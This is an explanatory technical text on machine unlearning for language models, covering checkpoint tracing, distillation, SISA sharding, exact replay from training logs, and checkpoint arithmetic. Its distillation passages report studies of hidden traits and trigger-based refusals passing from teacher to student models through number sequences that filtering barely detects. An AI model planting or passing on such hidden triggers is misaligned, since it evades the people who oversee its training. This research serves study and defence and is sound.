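With the log, the developer can work out which checkpoints the article has affected. Suppose the developer saved one every 5,000 steps, and the model trained on one of the edited copies at step 3,100 and on the original page at step 41,200. The only clean checkpoint is the one from before training began. A developer who searched by web address alone would miss the copy, restart from step 40,000, and get a model that had still trained on the article. The record should mark every affected checkpoint, including backups, because somebody may later build a new model from one.

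### Models and data that descend from the first

Any model that starts from an affected checkpoint inherits its weights, so the record should include every fine-tuned version and link it to its parent. The same applies to reward models, which score answers during fine-tuning. Developers often build a reward model from a copy of a language model, and its scores then influence the next model's weights. An article in the first model's training data could therefore affect a later model that never trained on it, although the effect of one article through a reward model is probably tiny.

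Influence can also pass through text alone. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher, either from text the teacher wrote or from the probabilities it assigned to each token. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) counted a passage as memorised if a model given its first 50 tokens reproduced the next 50 exactly. The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that an ordinary model of the student's size had not, and a student trained on the teacher's probabilities picked up only 18 of them. Students trained on teacher-written text picked up 2.7 times as many.

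That is reassuring, but the student in the main experiment had trained on the same documents as the teacher, so the result does not isolate what passes through the teacher alone. *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025) studied student translation models that never directly saw the original training data. They still memorised more of it than models of the same size trained on it directly. The increase was 3.4% for exact matches and 57% on a stricter test, in which the model reproduces the full translation from only part of the source sentence.

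Synthetic text can also reveal which records its generator trained on. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on film reviews, had it write new ones, and gave an attacker only the synthetic reviews. Given one review from the training data and one from outside it, the attacker ranked the training review higher 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For news articles the figure was 66%. The synthetic text leaked less than the model itself did, since a planted record had to occur eight times as often in the training data to be equally exposed.

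Generated text can also pass on traits unrelated to its content. Cloud and colleagues prompted a teacher model to love a certain animal, had it write number sequences, and trained a student model on the numbers. The student came to prefer the same animal. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the effect in Qwen, found it weaker in Gemma and found almost none in Ministral. In the paper's most extreme case, the share of a Qwen student's answers that named Donald Trump rose from 0.06% to 78%. A simple classifier could barely tell one teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, so filtering the text would probably not have helped.

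However, the effect may be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a LoRA adapter. It also depended on the adapter's size and on the prompt. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and in 12.9% with an empty prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. But *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports that hidden traits become easier to recover as the amount of generated data grows, which is a concern for developers who train on a lot of it.

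A preference for wolves is very different from the contents of an article, and Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) come closer to the removal problem in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They trained a teacher on practice questions from a science test, then trained a small student on number sequences the teacher produced. The student scored 56.3% on the test's unseen questions, compared with 47.4% for a student of an ordinary teacher. On a second, harder test, the gap was only 1.5 percentage points. They also trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger. Students trained on those teachers' text refused at most 3% of such requests, but students trained to match the teachers' probabilities on ordinary prompts refused between 19% and 85.5%.

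The record for generated data should include the name of the model that wrote it, the prompts, and whether the student learned from the model's text or its probabilities. The prompts matter because *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found that both the generator and its prompts affect which traits pass to a student. Any documents in those prompts need their own links, because the forty questions take their facts directly from the article, regardless of what the generator had learned.

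How far the developer must follow these links depends on the kind of removal it has promised. For the virology request, it can test each descendant for hazardous ability and leave alone those that have none. Exact removal allows no such exception, because each descendant must match a run that never used the article, and a student does not match if the article changed its training text. *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning For Distillation* (2025) describes a method that retrains part of the student whenever someone removes data from its teacher.

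## Training separate models on separate shards

In ordinary training, a single model trains on all the data, so a copy of the publisher's article that appears early in training affects every later checkpoint. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed splitting the data among several models so that each document influences only one of them. They called the method SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training.

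### The procedure

The developer splits the data at random into equal shards, with each document in exactly one shard, and trains a separate model on each shard. The models never exchange gradients or weights during training.

Within a shard, the developer adds the data in slices. The model trains on the first slice, then on the first two together, then on the first three, until it has trained on the whole shard. The developer saves a checkpoint before adding each slice, and sets the number of passes so that training takes the same total computation as it would without slices.

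Training a model on each new slice without repeating the earlier ones causes it to forget them. In *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures*, Mahi, Ferdous and colleagues (2026) trained small image classifiers on one slice after another and found that accuracy on the earlier slices fell. Overall accuracy was 69.7% when they mixed 20% of the earlier data back in, and 73.9% when they mixed in 40%. Their slices held different kinds of images, which probably made the forgetting worse than it would be with random slices.

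To answer a query, the developer runs every model and combines the answers, most simply by majority vote. Bourtoule and colleagues also considered training a controller to weight each model's answer. The controller improved accuracy only modestly, and a removal request could force the developer to retrain it too.

When someone requests a removal, the developer looks up the document's shard and slice, deletes the document, loads the checkpoint saved just before training on that slice, and retrains that shard's model from there. The other models never trained on the document, so they can stay as they are. The removal is exact relative to a set of SISA models trained without the document, but that set may be much weaker than a single model trained on all the retained data.

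### What a removal costs

With $S$ shards, removing one document means retraining on about $1/S$ of the data, or 5% if there are 20 shards. The saving shrinks quickly when there are several documents to remove. Suppose the woman wrote eight posts in the patients' forum, and the random split scattered them. Each post misses a given shard with probability 19/20, so all eight miss it with probability $(19/20)^8 \approx 0.66$. The developer has to retrain the other 34% of the models, about 6.7 out of 20. In general, a batch of $K$ documents affects on average

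$$S\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^{K}\right)$$

shards. Sixty documents affect about 19 of the 20, which leaves almost nothing to save. Bourtoule and colleagues found that the speed-up disappears at around three requests per shard, which is 60 here.

Handling the requests one at a time means more retraining for the developer. Sixty separate removals, each requiring retraining on a twentieth of the data, add up to three full training runs, while handling all sixty in one batch takes about 95% of a single run.

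Bourtoule and colleagues considered small batches realistic because Google's figures suggested about one removal request per million items. However, the formula depends on the number of requests, not on their share of the data. At one per million, the 3.16 billion documents that OLMoTrace searches would produce about 3,160 requests, far above the limit of 60.

Slicing saves less work than it first appears to. If a shard has four slices and training on one slice is one unit of work, the four stages take 1, 2, 3 and 4 units, or 10 in total.

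| Slice containing the document | Stages to repeat | Units of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 3, 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the best case, the developer repeats 4 units instead of 10, a speed-up of 2.5. The average is 7.5 units, a speed-up of only 1.33. With $R$ slices, the full work is $R(R+1)/2$ units and the average repeated work is $(R+1)(2R+1)/6$, so

$$\text{best speed-up} = \frac{R+1}{2}, \qquad \text{average speed-up} = \frac{3R}{2R+1} < 1.5$$

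With fifty slices, retraining is at best 25.5 times faster than retraining the whole shard, but only 1.49 times faster on average. The average is low because the developer has to repeat the last stages, which use the most data, wherever the document was. If a batch of deletion requests covers several documents from one shard, retraining has to start from the earliest affected slice, which reduces the saving further.

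Storage seems a weak objection to using SISA for language models, though Lizzo and Heck give it as one reason the method is rarely practical for them. Twenty shards with fifty slices each require a thousand checkpoints. For a 32-billion-weight model, a checkpoint takes about 384 gigabytes if each weight and each of its two Adam averages use four bytes. At $0.023 per gigabyte per month, the lowest price Bourtoule and colleagues quote, storing all thousand would cost about $8,800 a month. That is little compared with the $2.75 million it costs to train Olmo 3's larger model once.

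Until a developer can retrain an affected shard's model, they can use its last clean checkpoint, with some loss of accuracy. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, with five shards of four slices each. After about 40 deletion requests had hit the first slice of every shard between them, SISA had no usable model left. Their method lasted longer because they trained several copies of each model on the slices in different orders, so no single request could hit the first slice of every copy. It also ties slices to adapter layers, which the developer can switch off instead of loading a checkpoint.

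### Results on records and images

The main SISA results are from 2019 and come from classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Bourtoule and colleagues used 20 shards with 50 slices each and removed about 0.003% of each dataset in one batch. They measured speed by counting the examples to retrain on, after checking that training time is proportional to this count.

| | Purchase | SVHN | ImageNet |
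|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 250,000 shopping records | 605,000 pictures of house numbers | 1.28 million photographs |
| Classes | 2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Requests in the batch | 8 | 18 | 39 |
| Speed-up over full retraining | 4.63 | 2.45 | 1.36 |
| Loss of accuracy | Under 2 points | Under 2 points | 19.45 points (top-5) |

Top-5 accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct class is among the model's five highest-scoring ones. A single ImageNet model reached 92.87%, so a loss of 19.45 points is severe.

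SISA's speed-up falls on harder tasks mostly because of the number of requests, not the difficulty of the task. The formula for affected shards predicts speed-ups of about 3.0, 1.7 and 1.2 from sharding alone, and slicing accounts for most of the rest. On a smaller version of ImageNet with 100 classes, where the batch held only four requests, the speed-up was 8.01. Accuracy still fell by 16.7 points, so the accuracy loss does come from the task.

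The cause is the number of examples of each class in each shard. With 20 shards, each one gets about 3,000 of SVHN's roughly 60,000 pictures of each digit, but only about 64 of ImageNet's roughly 1,280 photographs per class. A large network can fit 64 photographs of a dog breed without learning to recognise the breed in new ones. Even on the simple tasks, using more than 20 shards lowered accuracy by more than 5 points.

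Bourtoule and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy by averaging the models' scores for each class instead of counting votes. On ImageNet, this reduced the loss in top-5 accuracy from 16.14 to 11.77 percentage points, averaged over the numbers of shards they tested.

Transfer learning, in which a developer starts from a model already trained on other data, helped much more. Researchers trained a base model on ImageNet, then adapted copies of it to separate shards of CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. With ten shards, accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points when only the top answer counted, and by under 1 point when any of the top five did. But this method makes only the adaptation data easy to remove, not pretraining data such as the woman's posts and the publisher's archive.

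### From votes to text

Votes are easy to count when models choose from a fixed set of labels, but twenty language models answering the same question will rarely write the same sentence, so there is usually no majority. Most methods instead average the models' probabilities for the next token, pick a token and give the extended text back to all the models. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) points out that this sidesteps the problem of combining whole texts.

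Combining the models' predictions one token at a time can produce answers that none of the models would give. Suppose half the models have learned that a bridge opened in May 1932, and the other half that it opened in June 1941. Averaging gives "May" and "June" equal chances. If the answer starts with "May", the first group predicts 1932 and the second may still predict 1941, in which case the combined system writes "May 1941" as often as "May 1932".

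Sharding also makes the combined models worse at recalling rare facts. If three documents mention when a village was founded, at most three of the twenty models can learn the date, and averaging their predictions with those of the other seventeen makes the correct date less likely. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* found that rules favouring tokens on which the models agree worked better than plain averaging, but it tested different prompts and ready-made models from several families, not models trained on separate shards. With shards, such a rule would probably suppress even more of what only a few models have learned.

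Training twenty models, each on a twentieth of the data, takes no more examples than training one model on all of it. But all twenty have to run to generate each token, so if each is as large as the original model, they need about twenty times the computation and memory. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) lists this among its reasons for calling SISA impractical for language models. The developer could make each model smaller, but that would further weaken models already limited by having less data. For a widely used chatbot, serving costs look like a much bigger obstacle than checkpoint storage.

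### Recent tests on language models

Researchers have mostly avoided sharding the pretraining data of a language model. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that sharding methods are mainly applied to further training of an already pretrained model. The newer tests of SISA are also small. Mahi and colleagues split CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images, into two or three shards.

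In *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models of 0.7 to 1.5 billion weights on data from up to 2,500 sources, such as individual social media users. In one comparison, they divided the sources into random groups and fine-tuned a separate model for each group, which is close to SISA without the voting. Using more groups reduced the computation needed to remove data but lowered accuracy.

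One approach merges models trained on separate sources, so the developer only has to run one. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the base model on each source, calculates how much each weight changed, and adds all these changes to the base model. To remove a source, the developer subtracts its changes from the merged model. Each source's changes aren't stored separately, to save space, so the developer first has to reproduce them by training on the unwanted data again with the same software and hardware. Removing 500 sources one after another took about 250 times less computation than retraining on the remaining sources each time.

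Plain merging failed when there were many sources. With 200 of the invented authors from the TOFU test, the merged model did no better than the base model before fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues fixed this with masks, which select the weights that matter for one source. Before training, they pick a random direction for every weight and let each source move the weight only in that direction. The mask records which weights the source moved. Each mask depends only on those random directions and its source's own data, so removing one source does not invalidate the masks of the others. With masks, the models assigned a probability of 99% to the right answers about the TOFU authors.

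The masks for 500 sources take as much storage as about 16 full models. The system must also identify which source a query concerns in order to choose a mask. That is easy when each customer has their own data, but a general chatbot would have to predict the source. The method also requires a base model that was not trained on the unwanted data.

### Deciding which documents share a shard

Random sharding suits a developer who cannot predict removal requests. It works badly for the publisher's archive, because its thousands of articles would be scattered across every shard. If the archive had its own shard, the developer could drop that shard's model without retraining anything. If all eight of the woman's posts were in the same shard, one model would need retraining instead of 6.7. Designs that train a separate expert for each data owner take this idea further.

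Bourtoule and colleagues tested grouping records by risk of removal for an imagined company with users in three countries. One country supplied 10% of the data but had ten times the request rate of the largest. Their program sorted the records by risk and filled each shard until its expected number of requests reached a limit, so high-risk records ended up together in a few small shards. On average, the company had less data to retrain on than with random sharding, but accuracy was 94.4% rather than 95.7%. They also warned that people whom a model treats unfairly may be more likely to want their data removed, so grouping them together could make its predictions less fair.

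*IDSISA* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) instead groups together the examples likely to need removal, using influence functions, which estimate how strongly each example affects a model. After a removal, the retrained model also learns from the unaffected models to recover some of the accuracy lost to isolation. S K and colleagues describe the retraining as exact and this recovery step as an approximation. They tested the method on image and language tasks, using small networks of older types.

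Grouping by content can weaken the guarantee. Kuo and colleagues point out that if an algorithm sorts data into clusters, leaving out one item might have changed where the others went. Exactly matching a model trained without that item would then require sorting and training everything again. The same concern seems to apply to influence scores, which also depend on the rest of the data. A fixed rule such as "one shard per publisher" avoids this problem.

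Shards can also be partly isolated. *SAFE* (Dukler, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) lets some shards use data from others and represents these permissions as a graph. An arrow from shard A to shard B means that A's adapter also trains on B's data, so removing an item from B requires retraining both adapters.

How the shards are linked determines how much data the developer must process again after a removal. Suppose each adapter trains on data from eight shards. If the shards form closed groups of eight, a removal affects eight adapters, but they all use the same eight shards. If the links are random, a removal affects about eight adapters that each use a different set of shards, so the developer may have to retrain on data from around 64 shards. A shard that is unlikely to receive removal requests, such as one with synthetic or carefully checked data, can be used to train every adapter with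 almost no expected increase in retraining.

Dukler and colleagues tested this on seven image datasets, training small adapters on a frozen vision model. They also combined SAFE with prototypes, a method that compares each new picture with the average for each class. Removing a picture from an average takes almost no computation. The table gives mean accuracy over the seven datasets.

| Shards | SISA | SISA with prototypes | SAFE |
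|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 81.4% | 81.4% | 82.8% |
| 64 | 68.5% | 69.3% | 79.4% |
| 256 | 63.3% | 73.8% | 77.6% |

Without sharding, accuracy was 85.0%. SAFE beat SISA by 14.3 points at 256 shards, but adding prototypes to SISA closed most of that gap, and prototypes alone scored 77.0%. The case for sharing data between shards is stronger at 64 shards, where prototypes added less than a point to SISA. All the methods did worse on pictures unlike those the frozen model had trained on. For recognising car models, accuracy at 256 shards was 36.2% for SAFE and 7.0% for SISA, compared with 75.7% without sharding.

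### Requests that depend on the model's answers

SISA's guarantee assumes that removal requests don't depend on how the random split turned out. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) points out that this is often unrealistic, since people may request removal because of something a model revealed about them. The woman might ask for removal after a chatbot repeats her diagnosis, and the publisher might ask after finding its own sentences in an answer.

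The guarantee can fail, for example, with a dataset that contains every record exactly twice. The developer splits it at random into three shards, and each model memorises the records in its shard. The two copies of a record land in different shards two-thirds of the time, in which case two of the three models answer correctly and win the vote. If both copies land in the same shard, only one model answers correctly, and the system gets it wrong.

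Now suppose people remove every record that the system answers correctly. The only records left are those with both copies in one shard, so the system gets all of them wrong. Retraining from scratch would split the remaining records again, and the new system would get about two-thirds of them right. No model still contains a removed record, but the result differs from retraining because the old split now reflects which records people chose to remove.

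Gupta and colleagues also attacked real image classifiers with two and six shards. Networks tend to be overconfident about their own training examples, so the attackers guessed that each example belonged to the model most confident about it. They then removed the examples they had assigned to half of the shards. After full retraining, those shards would be the less accurate half in 50% of trials, but with SISA the rate differed from 50% on all three datasets.

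Gupta and colleagues' remedy applies differential privacy to the random choices made in training, such as the split, instead of to the data. The developer adds noise when combining the models' predictions, so that the published answers reveal little about those choices. Every answer uses up part of a privacy budget, and when the budget runs out, the developer has to retrain everything with a new split. A chatbot would exhaust the budget quickly because it makes a prediction for every token. Gupta and colleagues concede that their theorems give no useful guarantee in most realistic settings. In their experiments, however, adding a modest amount of noise during training stopped the attack and reduced accuracy only slightly.

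They also note that deterministic methods are not vulnerable in this way. A developer could assign each document to a shard by a fixed rule, such as a calculation on its identifier, and fix every random seed used in training. Retraining a shard on the same hardware and software would then reproduce one declared run bit for bit, regardless of why the removal was requested.

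## Replaying training from a saved checkpoint

Checkpoints can also shorten the retraining of an unsharded model. The developer finds the first batch that contained anything from the forget set, loads the last checkpoint saved before it, and reruns the rest of training without the forget set. This produces a single model trained on all the retained data, so there is no need to combine predictions from several models by voting or averaging.

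The checkpoint has to be saved before the model first trains on any of the forget set. In an early test with a tiny model, Abdullah X replayed training from a checkpoint saved after the model had trained on part of that set. The replay skipped the whole set, but its final weights still differed from those of a full retrain by up to 0.029.

### The training log

GPUs usually process a large batch in smaller groups of rows called microbatches. The training program adds up their gradients and updates the weights once the batch is complete. In *Unlearning at Scale*, the program also writes a 32-byte record for each microbatch.

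| Field | Bytes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the row identifiers, in order | 8 | Identifies the rows |
| Random seed | 8 | Repeats any random choices |
| Learning rate | 4 | Sets the size of the update |
| Optimizer step number | 4 | Links the microbatch to an update |
| End-of-batch flag | 1 | Marks when to update the weights |
| Number of rows | 2 | Gives the size of the microbatch |
| Checksum | 4 | Reveals a damaged record |

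The log contains no training text. A separate file with restricted access links each hash to its list of row identifiers. The log and this file together form the execution plan, an ordered list of what the training program did. For a run with 800,000 microbatches, the log is about 26 megabytes.

To remove data, the developer deletes the forgotten rows from the copy of the data that the replay will use, and loads the checkpoint with its optimizer state. The program then follows the plan:

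1. It sets the random seed and the learning rate to their logged values, ignoring the original learning-rate schedule.
2. It puts the microbatch together in the original order, with a dummy row of weight zero wherever a forgotten row stood.
3. It adds up the losses and gradients, to which the dummies contribute nothing.
4. At the end of each batch it updates the weights, unless every row in the batch was a dummy. In that case it skips the update.

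### Why the gaps have to stay

If the developer closes the gaps left by deleted rows, every later row moves to an earlier position, and nearly every later batch contains different rows. The model then processes many rows at a different point in training, when its weights are different.

To see the effect, suppose the toy model with one weight trains on two documents per batch, and each document moves the weight a quarter of the way to that document's best value. The first batch holds the news story (best value 4) and the forum post (10). The second holds the recipe (2) and an advertisement (8). The developer now removes the forum post.

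| | First batch | Weight | Second batch | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap kept | News story | 1 | Recipe, advertisement | 3 |
| Gap closed | News story, recipe | 1.5 | Advertisement | 3.125 |

Either run could serve as the reference for exact removal. But closing the gaps can shorten the run, and many learning-rate schedules depend on the total number of steps. A shorter run would then have used different learning rates from the start, so none of the saved checkpoints would match it. Keeping the gaps and the logged learning rates avoids this problem.

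### Tests on a single GPU

Abdullah X compared replayed models with models trained separately on the same plan without the forgotten data. The weights and optimizer state matched bit for bit for all three models.

| Model | Training replayed | Data removed | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | One pass over Wikipedia text | Four different forget sets | RTX A6000 |
| Pythia 2.8B | One pass over Wikipedia text | A random 5% | A100 |
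| Llama 3.2 1B | Fine-tuning on TOFU | 10% of the invented authors | RTX A6000 |

A replay of the smallest model with nothing removed also reproduced all 162 million weights. Developers can run a similar check. Abdullah X suggests training for 100 steps twice, comparing the results, and then replaying another 100 steps from a checkpoint. If any bit differs, the developer can fix the cause before spending money on the full run.

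All three models had finished pretraining before the experiments began, so the tests removed only data from a short period of additional training. Each test also handled only one removal request. In practice, requests keep coming, and the developer would have to retire old checkpoints and save new ones during each replay.

The tests provide little evidence about how much a model forgets, because the Llama model had apparently learned very little about any of the authors to begin with. It gave the correct answers about the retained authors an average probability of 0.165, compared with 0.880 for a reference model trained separately. For the removed authors, the average was 0.168 before removal and 0.167 afterwards.

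### Repeating a run on a large cluster

Exact repetition is harder on many GPUs because computers round the result of each addition, which means the total can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, since 100.4 rounds down to 100 both times. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. GPUs split long sums into parts, and the split depends on the number and model of GPUs and sometimes on the timing of the calculation.

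Developers can fix the order of additions so that the same machines always give the same result. *DASH* (2026) describes this as increasingly standard practice in industry. In attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another, fixing the order can cut the speed of the gradient calculation by up to 37.9%. Better scheduling made this calculation up to 1.28 times faster. The overhead for a whole training run can be small. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites 2% for Megatron Core, a library for training large models.

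A removal request may arrive years later, though, when the developer has replaced the GPUs or divides the work among them differently. Rhyner and colleagues changed the division of work partway through a run that used ordinary 4-bit arithmetic. The loss diverged from that of an unchanged run right after the first change, and the gap later reached 4.2%. Their method checks whether each sum is exact and recomputes those it cannot certify. An 8-billion-weight model trained this way for 200 steps ended with identical weights and optimizer state on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs. Changing how the work was divided among the AMD GPUs made no difference either. For the larger inputs, the method made training steps 12% to 60% slower than ordinary 4-bit training. The tests used at most four GPUs at a time.

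In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe the closest thing to a replayable pretraining run. They trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100 GPUs. They fixed the order of every sum and made the order of the documents independent of the number of GPUs. The run had to restart several times, and after each restart they compared hashes of the repeated steps with those from the first attempt. Anyone can replay one of the run's 80,957 steps on a single GPU and check the result. But training was 5.2 times slower than with ordinary software on the same cluster.

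Donaghy and colleagues built the system for audits and did not test removal, which would require some changes. Their program joins all documents into one long stream and cuts it into rows of equal length, so deleting a document would shift everything after it. The developer would have to replace the document with filler of the same length. Giving the document zero weight would not be enough, because its text could still affect the predictions for later documents in the same row.

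Their program also skips five updates whenever the gradient exceeds a limit, which happened twice. Without the forget set, the gradient might exceed the limit at different steps. The developer therefore has to decide in advance whether a replay repeats the recorded skips or applies the rule to the new gradients.

Reinforcement learning, which many developers use in fine-tuning, adds another difficulty because the model trains on its own answers. Removing data changes the weights and therefore the answers, so the replay can reuse the logged prompts and random seeds but has to generate the answers again.

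A developer who cannot reproduce a run bit for bit can still remove data exactly under the definition by Bourtoule and colleagues, which compares probability distributions. The developer resumes from a checkpoint saved before training used any of the forget set and continues without that data. This produces each possible final model with the same probability as training without the forget set from the start, as long as the removal request did not depend on how the original run turned out. However, the developer cannot prove the removal by comparing two files.

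### Why scattered data makes replay expensive

Replay has to start before the earliest forgotten item, and with several items, the earliest usually comes near the beginning. Suppose training makes one pass over the data, and $k$ forgotten items fall at independent random points in it. Let 0 be the start of the run and 1 the end. The earliest item comes after point $x$ only if all $k$ do, which has probability $(1-x)^k$. Its average position is therefore

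$$\int_0^1 (1-x)^k\,dx = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

and the developer has to replay the rest:

$$1-\frac{1}{k+1} = \frac{k}{k+1}$$

| Items to remove | Average share of the run to replay |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

Removing the woman's eight posts would mean replaying 89% of the run on average, whereas with 20 random shards it required retraining 34% of the models. For the publisher's thousands of articles, replay would save almost no compute. Removing a single item can take little compute if it came late in the run, but the chance that nine items all fall in the second half is one in 512.

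Repeated passes make replay even more expensive, because the first pass already contains every item. With $E$ passes, the average share is

$$1-\frac{1}{E(k+1)}$$

so removing a single post after four passes costs 87.5% of the run.

As with shards, handling requests together saves computation. On average, handling nine single-item requests separately takes 4.5 training runs in total, while handling them together takes 0.9 of a run. But with so little saved over a full run, a developer might prefer to retrain from scratch using newer data and methods.

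The slowdown from reproducible training also affects how much time replay saves. If replay runs 5.2 times slower than ordinary training, removing nine items takes about 4.7 times as long as retraining from scratch with ordinary software. With a slowdown of 2%, it takes about 92% as long. So making a run reproducible on any hardware seems hard to justify for removal alone, but fixing the order of additions on one cluster may be worthwhile. After either kind of replay, the developer still has to rebuild any models derived from the old one.

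### Storing the checkpoints

A checkpoint has to include the optimizer state, which is larger than the weights. Using two bytes for each weight and four for each of its two Adam averages, a 70-billion-weight model needs

$$70 \times 10^9 \times (2+4+4)\ \text{bytes} = 700\ \text{GB}$$

per checkpoint, or 840 GB if the weights also take four bytes each. At the same storage price as for the shards, 100 checkpoints of 700 GB cost about $1,600 a month and 1,000 cost about $16,100.

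The extra checkpoints bring little benefit. When the earliest forgotten item falls between two checkpoints, the developer repeats on average half an interval of unaffected training, which is 0.5% of the run with 100 checkpoints and 0.05% with 1,000. A run would cost about $6 million, based on scaling up the cost of Olmo 3's larger model by size. Keeping 1,000 checkpoints instead of 100 would therefore save about $27,000 per removal but cost an extra $14,500 a month, so it would pay off only if removals happened at least every two months or so. It would save almost nothing on large requests, because their earliest item often comes before the first checkpoint.

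Abdullah X proposes storing the bitwise difference between each training state and the next, so that a developer who notices data to remove within a few steps can undo the latest steps exactly. For a 70-billion-weight model, the differences in the weights alone would take 140 GB per step before compression. The published results include this method only for a toy model.

### Putting removable data last or first

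Replay takes much less compute if the removable data comes late in training. If the publisher's whole archive sits in the last 5% of pretraining, removing it means repeating at most that 5% plus the later fine-tuning, however many articles the archive contains. The developer could place data this way when its licence has an end date.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues recommend the opposite order for sensitive data. They trained six models, each with 1 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens, inserting book passages, biographies, chats and test questions during different parts of training, some of them up to 256 times. When the insertions came only in the first quarter, the final model had not memorised them. When they came only in the last quarter, more text could be extracted from the model than when they were spread over the whole run. Checkpoints saved during training showed that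 the model forgot texts once it stopped encountering them.

These recommendations have different goals. Placing data late in training makes sense when the developer can predict which data it will have to remove and is willing to replay training. Until the data is removed, the model is more likely to reproduce it than if it had come earlier. Approximate unlearning is also a poor fallback, since Yu and colleagues found that forgetting was generally slowest for data that came last.

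Early placement suits data such as the woman's posts if the developer is unlikely to replay training for one person but wants to reduce the risk of the model repeating her words. The posts still influence the weights, so this does not count as removal, and removing them exactly would require replaying almost all of training. Early placement also works only if no copies appear later in training. Wei and colleagues note that their tests give only a lower limit on what a model has memorised.

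Placing the virology data late also lets the developer release the last checkpoint before that data as the public version and continue training a copy for the biosecurity laboratory. Each version then needs its own fine-tuning. Placing the data early would be a bad choice because the laboratory needs the knowledge, and a model that can no longer reproduce a paper's text may still be able to apply its methods.

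Moving a large source to one end of training might also make the model worse. The *Hubble* experiments didn't test this, since the inserted text made up only 0.08% of the training tokens.

Wei and colleagues also found that diluting the same insertions in 500 billion training tokens, rather than 100 billion, made models memorise them less. Dilution therefore gives some protection to a developer who can't predict which data will need to be removed.

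### Approximate removal with an old checkpoint

Old checkpoints can also help when replay is impractical. *Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi et al., 2025) proposes Model State Arithmetic (MSA), a method that estimates the effect of the forget set on an old checkpoint and subtracts that effect from the final model.

The developer takes a checkpoint with weights $\theta_0$ from before the forget set entered training and fine-tunes it on the forget set alone, which gives $\theta_1$. The difference $\theta_1-\theta_0$ is the forget vector. Fine-tuning on a sample of retained data of the same size gives $\theta_2$, and $\theta_2-\theta_0$ is the retain vector. If $\theta_D$ stands for the final model's weights, the edited model is

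$$\theta_{\text{unlearn}} = \theta_D - \alpha(\theta_1-\theta_0) + \beta(\theta_2-\theta_0)$$

The compute MSA needs depends on the size of the forget set, not on how much training came after it. Unlike amnesiac unlearning, MSA needs no log of updates, and it uses checkpoints that developers usually save anyway.

The number $\alpha$ controls how much to subtract, and $\beta$ controls how much to add back. In the original toy example with three documents, the forget vector is 4, but the recipe step halved the forum post's effect, so with $\beta = 0$ the right value of $\alpha$ is 0.5. In a network, no single number can correct for everything that later training does to the effect. Rezaei and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by trying different values on a small part of the test questions.

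Researchers took a version of OLMo 2 with 7 billion weights, pretrained on about 4 trillion tokens, and trained it further on three benchmarks: TOFU; RESTOR, which adds false statements about real people and things; and MUSE-Books, which contains 29 books. They then tried to undo some or all of this training using checkpoints of different ages.

| | Tokens between checkpoint and new data | TOFU: answers matching the retrained model | RESTOR: correct answers | MUSE-Books: knowledge of retained books |
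|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | | 14% | 37.6% | 0.62 |
| MSA | 3.5 trillion | 31% | 45.7% | 0.51 |
| MSA | 1.8 trillion | 40% | 46.2% | 0.45 |
| MSA | 0.3 trillion | 44% | 47.3% | 0.63 |
| MSA | 0.1 trillion | 45% | 47.6% | 0.59 |
| MSA | None | 42% | 47.8% | 0.65 |
| Model without the forget set | | 99% | 49.8% | 0.67 |

A checkpoint about 300 billion tokens before the new data worked nearly as well as the one immediately before it. Much older checkpoints still worked on RESTOR, perhaps because false statements change the weights in a distinctive way, but on the other benchmarks they damaged knowledge the model was supposed to keep. Accuracy on the retained TOFU authors fell from 94% to 64% with the oldest checkpoint.

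On TOFU, the best of six methods that used only the final model matched the retrained model's answers 30% of the time. MSA did clearly better, but its best result, 45%, is still far from a full match. MSA can also overshoot, making the removed text less familiar to the model than it is to a retrained one. On MUSE-Books, Rezaei and colleagues used an attack that tries to tell training text from other text, where a score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The retrained model scored 0.45, while MSA scored 0.37 with the newest checkpoint and 0.14 with the oldest. An attacker could infer from such low scores that someone had removed the books.

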